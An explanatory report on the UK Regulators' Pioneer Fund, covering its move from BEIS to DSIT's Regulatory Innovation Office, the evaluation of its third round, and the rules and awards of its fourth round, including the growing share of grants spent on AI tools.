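# The UK Regulators' Pioneer Fund under DSIT and the Regulatory Innovation Office

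## What is the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, and how did the Regulatory Innovation Office come to run it?

The Regulators' Pioneer Fund is a UK government grant competition for regulators and local authorities that want to test new ways of regulating new technology. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) started it in 2018. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took it over in 2023 and, in October 2024, moved it into a new unit called the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO). Over four rounds, the government has offered up to about £34.6 million for 75 projects.

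The grants go to public bodies that write or enforce rules. Businesses benefit indirectly, if the rules become clearer or approvals come faster. For example, Coventry City Council worked with the Midlands Aerospace Alliance on the rules outside aviation law that hold back councils' use of drones in urban areas, according to the Regulatory Innovation Office's first annual report, *One Year On* (2025). Other recipients write guidance for firms, build digital tools or run a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a regulator and firms test a new product or rule under controlled conditions. The fund aims to remove barriers to innovation and help businesses get new products to market sooner, according to DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3 final evaluation report* (2026).

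The first round opened in 2018 and offered up to £10 million to 14 projects, all led by regulators. The second, in 2021, was also open to local authorities and offered up to £3.7 million to 21 projects. The average maximum per project fell from about £714,000 to about £176,000. AI was an optional theme from the start. The first round's competition page, *Regulators' Pioneer Fund*, let applicants choose to address one of four "Grand Challenges" from the government's industrial strategy: AI and data, clean growth, mobility and an ageing society.

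There is little evidence of the early funding's lasting effects. *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3* (2025), the National Centre for Social Research's interim evaluation of the third round, also covers interviews with the leads of only five of the 14 first-round projects. The leads reported that a culture of innovation had survived in their organisations and that the fund had promoted partnerships with innovators and other regulators, but they were judging their own work.

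### Why a regulator would need a grant

Regulators already have staff and budgets, but according to NatCen, their usual funding leaves no room for the risk of an experiment. The fund's grants pay for staff time and for trials that may fail. In the evaluators' model of how the fund should work, staff then learn by doing, and the regulator builds the lessons into its procedures. Innovators who deal with the regulator early find out what it needs from them and can get advice while their product is still in development. If this goes well, investors are less uncertain whether a product will reach the market.

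The RIO makes a broader case, based on four problems that the Government Chief Scientific Adviser identified in 2023. These include limited capacity and skills, since a sandbox takes time and money and a regulator may lack expertise in novel technology. Regulation is also fragmented, so a firm with a general-purpose technology such as AI may fall under several regulators at once and not know which to approach. Pacing is another problem, because rules often lag behind technology, but a regulator that writes them too early can stifle it.

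The last of the four is risk aversion. Regulators exist to protect the public from unsafe activities, and an official who approves something new takes on trouble they could have avoided by refusing. The RIO's example is a trial of drones carrying blood samples across central London, which the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) approved and later extended. The CAA gave particular weight to the benefit for the National Health Service (NHS), even though approval risked noise complaints and appeals.

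A grant helps with some of these problems more than others. It pays for staff and expertise, reduces what a failed trial costs the regulator, and can bring two regulators together for the length of a project. But a grant cannot change a statute, so when a trial shows that the law is the obstacle, the RIO has to ask the government department responsible for that area, the Treasury and the business department for an amendment.

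### From BEIS to the RIO

The Better Regulation Executive, the unit within BEIS that worked on regulatory reform, set up the fund and oversaw its early years. In *Evaluation of Regulator's Pioneer Fund (Round 1)* (2021), the Executive and the evaluators, Kantar Public, jointly thank BEIS and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, for their support. In February 2023 the government broke up BEIS and created DSIT, which inherited the fund, including a third round that BEIS had already awarded. DSIT's Technology and Innovative Regulation Directorate became responsible for overseeing it.

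The RIO began as a promise in Labour's 2024 election manifesto. Labour won the election and launched the office on 8 October 2024. DSIT's launch announcement, *Game-changing tech to reach the public faster as dedicated new unit launched* (2024), placed the office within the department and gave it the existing functions of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund and the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advises on when and how to regulate new technologies. The office was also to build on the Regulators' Innovation Network, through which regulators share skills and good practice, according to UKAuthority's *UK government sets up Regulatory Innovation Office*.

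So the RIO began largely as a regrouping of what the government already had. In *UK government launches new Regulatory Innovation Office to reduce red tape*, the law firm Taylor Wessing called the office's mission statement somewhat vague and its status unclear. It pointed out that Labour had promised to bring together functions from across government, whereas the new office was also absorbing those of independent bodies such as the Regulatory Horizons Council.

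Official descriptions of the fund took time to reflect the transfer. NatCen's interim evaluation, which DSIT published on 22 May 2025, seven months after the RIO's launch, describes the Technology and Innovative Regulation Directorate as the team delivering the fund. NatCen had probably written that description some time before publication. DSIT opened the fourth round on the same day, and its *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 4* (2025) describes the fund as part of the RIO. By May 2026, the summary of the final evaluation named the RIO as the body delivering the fund.

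### What the office can and cannot do

The RIO had no chair for its first five months, until the government appointed Lord Willetts, a former universities and science minister, in March 2025. By its own count, the office had engaged with more than 150 businesses and worked with more than 40 regulators by October. Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO)* rightly treats the annual report behind those figures as a self-assessment of activity. The figures measure contact, which is easier to achieve than changing a rule.

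The Regulatory Innovation Office runs the Regulators' Pioneer Fund and the AI Capability Fund, a separate pot of up to £3.6 million for regulators' own AI projects. Its staff also work with a regulator and the affected firms on one specific barrier, in what the office calls deep dives. The office listens to businesses' complaints about regulation, sponsors the Regulatory Horizons Council and helps ministers tell regulators what they want. In April 2025, for instance, ministers Lord Vallance and Mike Kane wrote to the CAA about the government's priorities for drones.

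None of these tools lets the RIO overrule a regulator. Willetts describes the offer as "advice, support, encouragement and sometimes funding", and the office has committed to preserving the independence of regulatory decisions. In 2025, for example, a UK company won the country's first permanent approval to fly drones beyond the pilot's line of sight, but firms that wanted to treat crops from the air also needed authorisation from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to apply pesticides. The RIO could not grant this itself but took the problem up with HSE, and drones may now spread slug pellets on an experimental basis.

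Independent regulators can still face government pressure. At the launch, DSIT said the office would set priorities for regulators in line with the government's broader aims, and regulators will find a letter from two ministers hard to ignore even when it is not an order.

*Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026), a paper for King's College London, proposes a statutory UK Innovation Office. It would combine existing initiatives with stronger powers across all sectors, and would oversee both sandboxes, in which firms operate under modified rules, and the reform of regulations where a trial succeeds. The RIO can currently fund a trial, but it depends on other departments for the reform that should follow.

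### The priority technologies

DSIT gave the office four areas to start with: engineering biology, space, AI and digital technology in healthcare, and "connected and autonomous technology", which the RIO now calls drones and other autonomous technology. The RIO says it chose them for their growth potential, for the regulatory barriers they face and because it could make the biggest difference there. At the launch, DSIT also said that such technologies take longer to reach the market because they cut across existing regulatory frameworks.

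The barriers differ a good deal from one area to the next.

- **Engineering biology** uses synthetic biology and biotechnology to make products such as vaccines, fuels and cultivated meat. The RIO started with food. Anything that people did not commonly eat before 1997 counts as a "novel food" and needs authorisation, and until recently meat grown from cells had no clear route through that process. The RIO expects its funding to halve approval times for the most innovative foods, which is a forecast and not yet a result.
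- **Space** companies often have to give the same information to several regulators. Firms that want to repair or assemble satellites in orbit also lack clear guidance on how regulators will treat missions of that kind.
- **AI in healthcare** raises problems of classification. "Ambient scribe" software listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Some of these products fall under the medical device regulations, and developers need to know when a feature stops being documentation and starts to support a diagnosis.
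- **Drones** face their greatest barriers when they fly beyond the pilot's line of sight, where unclear rules have led to slow and inconsistent approvals. The CAA has since introduced a standard risk assessment, which the RIO credits with cutting approval times for complex operations by more than 60%.

The government also justifies the list by the four sectors' combined economic value, which the RIO puts at over £100 billion. The notes to a later DSIT announcement, *Red tape to be slashed for British robotics and defence innovators* (2026), break this down into £45 billion for drones, about £35 billion for space, £13.5 billion for health technology and a further £14 billion. These are all projections for 2030, so they don't show what the sectors produce today. The total is also rough, because three of the figures measure gross value added (what an industry contributes to the economy) and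 the fourth measures gross domestic product.

That announcement, in January 2026, added robotics and defence, bringing the list to six. DSIT argued that robotics companies face overlapping rules. A company that builds autonomous inspection drones, for example, may need separate approvals under aviation, data protection and sector-specific safety rules, which can take months. DSIT also cited research suggesting that wider use of robots in seven sectors could add £150 billion to the economy. For defence, ministers cited the Strategic Defence Review's aim of getting equipment to the armed forces faster, and technologies such as self-operating vessels that also have civilian uses. Firms in both sectors can report regulatory barriers to the RIO through a pilot portal.

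Financial services are not among the original four priorities of the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) or the later additions. At the launch, DSIT named the transport, health and environment departments as the office's partners, but no financial regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, arguably needed less help than most regulators because it already ran its own sandbox, which the organisers of the fund's first round had cited to applicants as an example to follow. In the RIO's account of its first year, the FCA appears only as a member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, alongside the regulators for communications, data protection and competition. In September 2025 the RIO gave the forum £800,000 to prototype a single online library of digital policy and regulation, which financial technology firms might well use.

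### The abolition of DSIT

The office's place in government is uncertain because the government announced in July 2026, after Andy Burnham became Prime Minister, that it would abolish DSIT. Under the plan in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy moves to the Cabinet Office, telecoms and online safety go to an enlarged culture department, and a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade takes on science and emerging industries. The plan does not mention the RIO or the fund. Two weeks later, Chi Onwurah, a senior MP and committee chair, was still asking where DSIT's teams would go, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). The new business department seems the most likely home for the office, given its remit.

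Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, restored the Better Regulation Executive, which founded the fund, at the October 2026 Budget. The executive is now a joint unit of the Treasury and the Office of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and its main task is to cut the administrative burden of regulation on business by 25% before the end of the Parliament. Ministers also propose a Regulation for Growth Bill, which would include powers to let businesses test new products in controlled regulatory environments.

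## What did the third round pay for, and what did it achieve?

The third round of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund paid for 24 projects, from drone trials to a tool that helps cafés label allergens. The evaluators found strong evidence that the project teams became more willing and able to support new technology. They found little evidence so far of change across whole organisations or in the market.

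BEIS, which still ran the fund, opened the competition on 19 July 2022 and closed it on 29 September, according to the government's list, *Projects selected for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (2022)*. A panel picked 24 of the 44 applications. The science minister, George Freeman, announced the awards on 30 November in *Innovative regulators given £12 million to accelerate introduction of delivery drones*. Nine projects were to run for eight months from January 2023, and the other 15 for 12 to 18 months from September 2023. DSIT was created about a month after the short projects began, and the long ones ran entirely under it.

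The choice of projects reflects the politics of 2022. Applicants had to address at least one of three government priorities: net zero, the cost of living and "place-based" innovation that helps particular areas. *Evaluation of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Round 3)* (Kotecha, Link and Stevens, 2025), the final report by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), describes these rules. The RIO and its priority technologies came in 2024.

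### Who received the money

The government offered up to £12 million, with a ceiling of £1 million per project. The grants on the official list add up to about £11.4 million. The smallest, £52,438, went to the National Institute for Biological Standards and Control for guidelines on treatments and tests that use the microbes in the human body. The largest, £998,815, went to Milton Keynes City Council. The long projects received £9.5 million of the total and averaged about £634,000 each, compared with about £207,000 for the short ones.

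Regulators led 15 of the projects and local authorities led nine, which together received £4.7 million. By subject, the grants divide roughly as follows.

| Field | Projects | Total grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and net zero | 5 | £3.15 million | Hydrogen as aviation fuel; data sharing between the water regulators |
| Transport | 5 | £3.05 million | Drone trials; a framework for testing autonomous vessels |
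| Business, housing, law and food | 6 | £2.50 million | A compliance advice service in Greater Manchester; a platform for company data |
| Health and care | 6 | £1.95 million | Greener use of medicines; AI devices and synthetic data at the MHRA |
| Workplace and nuclear safety | 2 | £0.73 million | A sandbox for safety technology in construction |

BEIS selected 24 winners, but according to a footnote on the list, the number of projects was "subject to agreement of contracts", so no award was final until the recipient had signed. All 24 went ahead, as shown by the evaluators' interviews with the leads of every project at both the start and the end. Some of the sums changed. The CAA's award was £961,650 in the announcement but is £939,150 in the list, which the government last updated in October 2025. The award to Plymouth's council rose from £842,490 to £916,112.

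### Drone deliveries and hydrogen flight

Milton Keynes already had delivery robots and self-driving passenger shuttles, and the council wanted to add drones. It planned 18 months of trials with Cranfield University and the Satellite Applications Catapult's drone port at Westcott. The drones might deliver parcels, inspect buildings or carry medical equipment in an emergency. They would share their positions in real time. The council hoped the trials would lead to a permanent testbed and help shape national rules.

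Councils can fund drone trials but need a regulator's approval to run them. Kotecha and colleagues report that local authorities could not run planned trials of autonomous vehicles as intended, because the trials did not meet the sector regulator's requirements. One project had to cut its testing sharply because the regulator would not allow its vehicles where other aircraft were flying. On another, a contractor pulled out of a drone sandbox it no longer expected to be profitable. Some councils ended up illustrating how the vehicles could be useful, without deploying them. The final report anonymises these examples, so it is unclear whether Milton Keynes was among them. The evaluators suggest that earlier cooperation with the regulators might have saved the original plans or produced more realistic ones.

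The CAA's hydrogen project did not have this problem, because the CAA writes the safety rules itself. Hydrogen propulsion could allow flights without carbon emissions, but the technology is at an early stage. Manufacturers do not yet fully understand the safety risks or know how to get a hydrogen aircraft certified. The CAA used its grant to bring its staff together with aviation companies and academics to study the risks, find gaps in the CAA's policies and recommend new ones. The project aimed to prepare rules before the aircraft were ready, so it could meet that aim long before any of them carried passengers.

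### How NatCen evaluated the round

BEIS commissioned NatCen in 2022 to carry out a three-year evaluation, which DSIT later managed. NatCen's interim report covers the nine short projects. It draws on 47 "encounters", mostly interviews, according to its summary, but 38 according to its main text. The evaluation's timetable lists the report under January 2024, but DSIT did not publish it until May 2025. The final report, published in May 2026, covers all 24 projects and draws on 99 interviews, group discussions and observed meetings.

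By the final report's breakdown, 73 of the 99 were with insiders, meaning people who had run funded projects or administered the fund. Another 17 were with businesses and others who stood to benefit, and six were with organisations that had applied unsuccessfully or not applied. The evaluators also observed two meetings and interviewed one outside expert, from the Regulatory Horizons Council, which the RIO sponsors.

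The way NatCen found some of these people could also bias the findings in the fund's favour. Kotecha, Link and Stevens (2025) explain in the accompanying technical report that they chose projects from earlier rounds partly on the RIO's assessment of whether they had achieved lasting results. Project leads then made the first contact with the businesses.

NatCen had no control group and used contribution analysis, a way of judging from evidence whether a programme plausibly helped cause an outcome. The researchers start with a theory of how the programme should work and turn it into claims that evidence could support or contradict. One claim is that a funded trial shows managers that a new method works, and that the regulator then comes to see innovation as part of its job. The researchers gather evidence on each step, look for other explanations and revise the claims as they learn more.

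At the end, they rate each claim from very weak to very strong on three criteria. Plausibility means the explanation is clear and logical. Completeness means it covers all the steps and leaves no serious alternative explanation. Strength of evidence depends on how far the evidence supports the claim, how many kinds of source agree and whether the researchers reached the right people.

This procedure is more disciplined than collecting opinions, but it has weaknesses. The researchers looked for alternative explanations mainly by asking interviewees whether anything besides the fund had contributed, and a project lead who hopes for another grant has little reason to mention any. The claims also changed during the evaluation, after workshops with the fund's staff. The fifth claim, originally that the fund leads to new products and services and brings better ones to UK markets, became that the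 fund improves the regulatory environment. Contribution analysis allows such revisions, but this one replaced an outcome that researchers could count with one that is much harder to measure.

### The six claims

The final report tests six claims, because the researchers split their third claim in two.

| Claim about the fund | Plausibility | Completeness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
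| It creates a culture of innovation among regulators | Very strong | Strong | Strong |
| It makes regulators more capable of supporting innovation | Very strong | Strong | Strong |
| It gets regulators to work together | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
| It influences other regulators at home and abroad | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| It improves engagement with industry | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
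| It creates a regulatory environment that enables innovation | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

On the technical report's scale, "weak" describes evidence that generally contradicts a claim. But in the two cases where evidence was rated "weak", the evaluators say they had too little of it, so "untested" would be a better description.

**Culture.** The most convincing sign of a changed culture is that some regulators expected to keep paying for their projects after the grant ended. Their budgets are tight, so they presumably value the projects. Twelve of the 24 projects had found or expected further funding: six expected to fund themselves, five had found money elsewhere, mainly from government departments, and one planned to charge its users. The evaluators consider further funding the most important factor in whether a project has lasting results, because almost all the new tools and methods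 were still at an early stage.

Some businesses told the evaluators that new attitudes to risk had not reached other staff in the organisations, such as those who check compliance. The claim of change also depends heavily on senior leaders having changed their minds, but the evaluators heard this from project leads, not the leaders themselves.

**Capability.** All the projects produced significant learning, and in six cases the regulator was putting a new tool or service into full use. The only firms Kotecha and colleagues interviewed had taken part in the projects, so they cannot say how well the new tools work for businesses that did not help design them.

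Almost all the projects worked with another regulator to some extent. The evidence of collaboration was strongest in four cases, where joint work continued after the grant or another regulator contributed money. The thwarted vehicle trials are evidence against this, but the evaluators treat them as exceptions.

The Environment Agency, Ofwat and the Drinking Water Inspectorate used a £680,000 grant to explore sharing their data, and the government later announced a merger of the water regulators. The evaluators also suggest that the fund may have contributed to the merger, though they cannot confirm this. A merger on that scale has many possible causes, and there is little reason to single out a data project.

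**Influence on other regulators.** Some third-round applicants said earlier projects had inspired them, and many projects worked with regulators abroad. But the evaluators could not explain how a finished project changes what another regulator does, and had too little evidence from foreign regulators to check. One project lead said, "we are being regarded as world thought leaders". The final report also records a warning that the UK could lose credibility if it claims to lead the world in fields where other countries disagree.

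**Industry.** Engagement worked best in sandboxes, where firms had long and close contact with a regulator. This especially helped small companies, which often lack the staff to deal with regulators. But a sandbox has room for only a few firms. Projects that wrote guidance consulted more widely, though in less depth. Some businesses did not want a say. One project lead told NatCen that firms tended to complain about regulation but had little to suggest when asked, and put this down to "a fear of responsibility".

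The evaluators found a few companies that owed their existence directly to a project, including some that had been through sandboxes and some university spin-offs. They do not know whether the fund has led indirectly to any others. They add that regulation may matter less than it seems early in a product's development, because industry standards are often the main benchmark until about the prototype stage.

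DSIT's published summary is more positive. It states that the fund "contributed to a more supportive regulatory environment" and mentions early signs of progress towards greater investor confidence. The full report rates the evidence for that claim as weak and lists investors among the people future research should consult.

### Would the trials have happened without the fund?

The main argument for the fund is that it pays for trials that would not otherwise take place. Most of the people who say this received grants. Leads of the short projects told NatCen that without the money their work would not have happened, or would have happened piecemeal and two to ten years later. In the final report, project leads again call the fund the only reason for their results.

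Project leads are well placed to know whether their regulator had spare staff or other funding, and several said it had neither. But they had an interest in the fund's survival. The evaluators tried to limit this bias by keeping interviews anonymous, avoiding leading questions and checking answers against monthly progress forms, which the fund's administrators match to invoices. These checks can confirm that a project did the work, but not what would have happened if the grant had gone to someone else.

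The unsuccessful applicants are the closest thing to a comparison group. There were 20 unsuccessful applications, and NatCen interviewed four or five of the applicants. Some could not continue without the money. Others planned to apply again or to continue more slowly as funds became available. This supports the modest claim that the fund made some projects possible and sped up others.

But the interviews took place in January and February 2023, soon after the rejections, so they record what the applicants planned to do rather than what they did. The evaluation's timetable includes no later interviews with them. Following up all 20 would have given a rough test of what happens without a grant, even though the panel had presumably chosen the stronger bids.

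It is therefore quite credible that many of the trials needed the fund. That does not show that the trials improved regulation or brought products to market sooner, and according to the evaluation, the fund's influence becomes smaller and harder to trace over time.

### Problems with delivery

Most projects did what they had planned, with minor compromises. Their biggest difficulties came from the timetable. The short projects had about five weeks, including Christmas, between the award and the start date. Some could not recruit in time, and pay scales sometimes kept them from offering enough to attract skilled people. Experienced applicants coped better because they had lined up partners and contractors before they knew the result. Local authorities in particular struggled to pay for such preparation. The fund could release some money early, but only case by case.

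The long projects waited up to ten months to start, and in that time staff left, partners lost interest and contractors raised their prices.

The payment rules also caused trouble. The government paid monthly in arrears and tied spending to financial years. A project that began in January had to divide its budget at the end of March, and its leads worried about losing any money not spent by then. The fund's staff usually agreed to move money between periods. Project leads generally praised this flexibility and the monthly calls with staff, although one called the relationship purely "transactional". Another complained that the monthly paperwork took a whole day because it required every receipt.

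Other problems lay outside the fund's control. One local authority effectively went bankrupt and made key people redundant. A contractor failed to deliver a trial because of upheaval within the firm. One project had to drop its plan for a paid advice service because of public subsidy rules.

Applicants and project leads suggested a number of changes:

- a chance to test an idea with the fund's staff before writing a full application
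- mentoring for first-time applicants and examples of successful bids
- fuller feedback and clearer scoring for those who fail
- more time to set up short projects, and wider access to money before the start date
- more opportunities for projects to meet and learn from each other.

Kotecha and colleagues caution that grant rules, open competition and limited staff restrict how much the fund can change. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser's review of regulation had recommended opening the fund several times a year instead of holding a single annual competition.

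To fill the gaps in their evidence, the evaluators recommend that future research include interviews with investors, foreign regulators, senior leaders and firms outside the projects. They also suggest an annual survey of the tools and methods that the fund has paid for, which would be a cheap way to find out whether they last. The RIO says it is already applying lessons from the evaluation to the fourth round.

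## How was the fourth round run, and who received the money?

The Regulatory Innovation Office ran the fourth round as an open competition in the summer of 2025 and awarded £8.9 million to 16 projects, £3.4 million more than DSIT had advertised. About a quarter of the money went to projects on the RIO's priority technologies, less than went to projects on homebuying, planning and social housing.

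### The rules

DSIT opened the round on 22 May 2025 and closed it on 31 July. DSIT's competition brief allowed grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Projects could last six to 12 months and had to end by 30 September 2026.

Any UK body with a regulatory function in law could apply if it followed the Treasury's rules on handling public money. Eligible bodies included national regulators, councils and combined authorities, which are groups of councils that take some decisions together. Each body could lead up to three bids and join any number as a partner. Companies, universities and foreign regulators could take part, but only the lead applicant could claim the money, and it was responsible for how everyone spent it.

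DSIT set no limit on subcontracting, though it told applicants it would like regulators to build their own expertise. If a contractor does most of the work, much of the learning may leave with the contractor.

DSIT ruled out projects that:

- improved a regulator's own performance without significant benefits to businesses or innovators
- needed further government money after the grant to produce economic benefits
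- repeated or simply continued a project from an earlier round
- had no senior sponsor, or no agreement to share their findings with DSIT
- could not clearly define and explain their impact.

The fourth-round rules did not allow bids to rely on further government money. In the third round, however, the projects that found outside funding to continue got it mainly from government departments.

The timetable also looked likely to repeat the third round's recruitment problems. DSIT aimed to notify applicants by 30 September 2025 and expected projects to start the next day. It announced the winners on 22 October. Two of the winning projects were to run for 12 months, according to Legal Futures' *Government awards £1.75m to conveyancing data projects*. They could meet the original deadline only if they had started three weeks before the announcement, although DSIT's draft grant terms allowed it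 to change the dates.

Projects also could not move money between financial years, and a full-length project would be only halfway through when the financial year ended in March. In the third round, the fund's staff had usually agreed to such transfers. DSIT chose not to hold networking sessions, although earlier rounds had included online workshops where applicants could look for partners.

### How DSIT scored the bids

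Applicants answered five questions, each in up to 300 words.

| Question | Marks | What applicants had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale or demand | 20 | A problem for business, and evidence of demand for a different regulatory approach |
| Alignment | 20 | A fit with the government's priorities or the organisation's own |
| Team and resources | 20 | The partners, staff and equipment needed, and a named senior official in charge |
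| Governance and delivery | 20 | A work plan, the main risks, and plans for monitoring and evaluation |
| Added value | 20 | What the grant would add, value for money and how the benefits would last |

The brief originally gave the last question only 10 marks, which made a total of 90. DSIT corrected this in its answers to applicants' questions.

Two of the five questions, worth 40 marks, were about the ability to deliver. This probably favoured organisations that had run projects before and already had partners. DSIT told applicants to put evidence of demand in the bid itself and not to send letters of support from businesses, because the panel could not consider them.

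Applicants had less reason to show that they needed the money. DSIT asked whether the project could go ahead without the fund, but this was one of eight prompts under the last question, and a bid could score highly without covering every prompt. The same question included a table of 13 criteria, from affordability to equity, one of which was why the investment was required. Applicants had little space to cover all this, so few can have argued in detail that their project depended on the grant.

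Assessors scored the bids and an awarding panel made the final decision. DSIT reserved the right to take a "portfolio approach" and choose a lower-scoring bid over a higher-scoring one to spread the money across strategic areas, sectors and regions.

### From £5.5 million to £8.9 million

The UK government's *New funding for regulators to cut red tape* put the round's value at £5.5 million at launch. Five months later, the government's *Government cuts red tape to revolutionise public services with cutting-edge tech* announced £8.9 million, about 62% more. DSIT had reserved the right to raise or lower the total, but neither the announcement nor the competition pages explain the increase.

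They do not give the number of applications either, so the success rate cannot be compared with the third round's. DSIT may have received more good bids than it expected, or had money left over from elsewhere. The number of applications would help show which is more likely.

The six biggest grants total £5.2 million, so without the extra money, the advertised budget would have left almost nothing for the other ten.

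### The 16 awards

The grants total £8,890,378. The last column shows whether each project falls within one of the four technology areas the RIO was prioritising at the time, judged from the government's short descriptions.

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose | Priority area? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA | £1,000,000 | AI assistants for assessing clinical trials | Healthcare |
| Land Data | £999,592 | A new framework for property searches | No |
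| British Board of Film Classification | £988,852 | An AI tool to support age ratings for video | No |
| Milton Keynes Council | £781,817 | Licensing for robots that clean and de-ice pavements | Borderline |
| Council for Licensed Conveyancers | £742,700 | Trust standards for property data | No |
| Northumberland County Council | £725,912 | An AI tool for flood risk in planning applications | No |
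| London Fire Brigade | £535,722 | An AI app for assessing fire risk in buildings | No |
| Argyll and Bute Council | £508,193 | Standards for longer drone flights | Drones |
| Cambridge and Peterborough Combined Authority | £503,400 | An online one-stop shop for entrepreneurs | No |
| Care Quality Commission | £488,778 | AI note-taking in non-clinical settings | Healthcare |
| Environment Agency | £413,781 | An AI guide to the rules for heat networks | No |
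| Glasgow City Council | £348,000 | A handbook on smart sensors in social housing | Borderline |
| Greater London Authority | £294,483 | Reuse of disused underground pipes and cables | No |
| MHRA | £259,250 | Synthetic patient data for clinical trials | Healthcare |
| Information Commissioner's Office | £192,865 | A public panel on neurotechnology | Borderline |
| North Sea Transition Authority | £107,033 | Easier access to offshore data, partly through a chatbot | No |

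The average grant was about £556,000, up from about £474,000 in the third round. The third round's average was lower because it included nine short projects with small grants. Its longer projects averaged about £634,000, so the increase does not mean that the fund gave more to similar projects.

Local bodies, including the London Fire Brigade, led seven of the projects and received about £3.7 million. This was 42% of the money, almost the same share as in the third round. Five of the seven are in England and two in Scotland. None is in Wales or Northern Ireland, even though DSIT could have used the portfolio approach to spread the money across regions.

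Half the projects went to organisations that had also won grants in the third round: the MHRA (twice), the Care Quality Commission, the Environment Agency, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Greater London Authority, and the councils of Milton Keynes and Argyll and Bute. DSIT said it would not favour bids that built on earlier projects, but experienced applicants may still write better bids.

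Applicants also had to propose something new. They could use earlier results to explore a new area, but they could not propose to fully test or implement an earlier project. The MHRA's synthetic data project seems close to breaking this rule, because the agency had received £750,387 in the third round to study synthetic data in clinical trials. The panel may have considered the new project different enough because it is about trials for cancer and childhood seizures.

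### Did the money follow the priorities?

DSIT "strongly" encouraged bids on the RIO's four original priority areas but did not require them. The priority areas came under one of four themes. The other three were regional and national growth, more productive public services, and the government's wider missions and industrial strategy. Applicants could also earn marks for alignment by showing that a project suited their own organisation's priorities.

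Four projects clearly belong to the priority areas: the MHRA's two, the Care Quality Commission's and Argyll and Bute's. Together they received about £2.26 million, or 25% of the money. No project is plainly about space or engineering biology. The RIO was working on both in other ways, such as helping to develop rules for satellite missions.

The share depends on how strictly one reads the list. Milton Keynes's robots are autonomous, but they are not drones and may not count as the "connected autonomous vehicles" in the brief. Including them raises the share to 34%. Robotics became a separate priority in January 2026, three months after the award, so the project would qualify under the current list. Neurotechnology could help people with paralysis, and Glasgow's sensors can monitor people who need care as well as detect damp. It would be a stretch to count both projects as digital healthcare,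 but doing so would bring the share to 40%.

The third round is a useful comparison because BEIS chose its projects almost two years before the RIO existed. By the same strict reading, the grants in *Projects selected for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (2022)* include about £2.4 million for drones and for AI and digital technology in healthcare. That is 21% of the round, or 29% if Plymouth's project on autonomous vessels is counted. The priority areas' share rose by only four or five percentage points after the RIO adopted them. One large grant could account for that difference, so there is little sign that the list of priorities changed where the money went.

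Homebuying, planning and social housing received about £2.8 million through four projects, although none of them was on the list of priority areas. Without a list of applications, it is impossible to tell whether the panel preferred these bids on merit or few regulators in the priority areas applied.

### The projects without AI

Half of the government's descriptions mention neither AI nor synthetic data. Two of the three largest grants in this group are for conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property from seller to buyer. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers, which regulates specialist property lawyers, is working on a framework for trusted property data, which presumably would save lawyers from rechecking the data. Legal Futures reports that the council's partners are the Open Property Data Association and Raidiam, a company that helped pioneer Open Banking, which lets people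 share their financial data securely. Land Data is building the next generation of the National Land Information Service, which gives access to official property searches.

Argyll and Bute wants to send medicines and post between its islands by drone, beyond the pilot's line of sight and over longer distances than the rules currently permit. The government expects this to cut some delivery times from hours to minutes. In the third round the council received £250,000 to study how drones could share airspace off the west coast with other aircraft, so the new project looks like a next step. The council needs the Civil Aviation Authority's permission to fly, and a similar need for permission thwarted several councils' vehicle trials in the third round.

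Milton Keynes, which received the second-largest grant in the group, also plans to run a trial, in its case of pavement robots. The other four projects depend less on a successful trial. Glasgow plans to review how landlords can use smart sensors in social housing and then write a handbook. The Greater London Authority is looking for ways to reuse disused pipes and cables for new infrastructure. Cambridge and Peterborough's website is meant to help entrepreneurs with basic tasks such as registering a company and protecting intellectual property. The Information Commissioner's Office is asking members of the public how they expect regulators to treat neurotechnologies, which connect directly with the brain. An organisation can finish a handbook or a public panel on time without changing anything, so completion will be a weak test of success for these projects.

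### After September 2026

The original deadline for the projects passed on 30 September 2026. Each project has to publish a report on what it did and learned, take part in an evaluation of the round, and give the government a short update a year after the project ends. For projects that finished on the deadline, that update is due in autumn 2027, so evidence of lasting effects will be available then at the earliest.

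DSIT asked applicants to plan for evaluation from the start, with performance indicators and full access to data on their results. This should give evaluators better evidence than interviews alone. But DSIT left open whether it would hire an independent evaluator or use "another evaluation mechanism". The data and planning requirements also apply only to the winners, so unless evaluators contact unsuccessful applicants separately, they will again struggle to show what would have happened without the grants.

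The breakup of DSIT could make the follow-up harder. It was announced about ten weeks before the projects' deadline, while they were still supposed to send DSIT monthly reports on progress and spending. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the former department had not yet been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). Whichever department inherits the fund will need to collect the updates and carry out the evaluation.

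The government does not appear to have announced a fifth round. In June 2025 DSIT told applicants that it expected no new funding before April 2026, and that any future funding would depend on the spending review and the Treasury's approval.

Two later developments could affect the case for another round. Regulators would presumably need staff to supervise the product tests that the proposed Regulation for Growth Bill would allow, and the fund has supported work of that kind. According to Business Quarter, the restored Better Regulation Executive aims to save businesses £5.6 billion a year in administrative costs, and William Sargent, who led it from 2005 to 2009, is back as chair. If ministers designed a fifth round around that target, projects like Cambridge and Peterborough's one-stop shop would fit better than drone trials.

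## How much of the funding went to AI, and for what?

AI projects received about 3% of the money in the third round of the Regulators' Pioneer Fund and 48% in the fourth. The third-round AI projects were about how to regulate AI products that other organisations make. In the fourth round, regulators and local authorities received money to build or test AI tools for their own work or for the people they serve.

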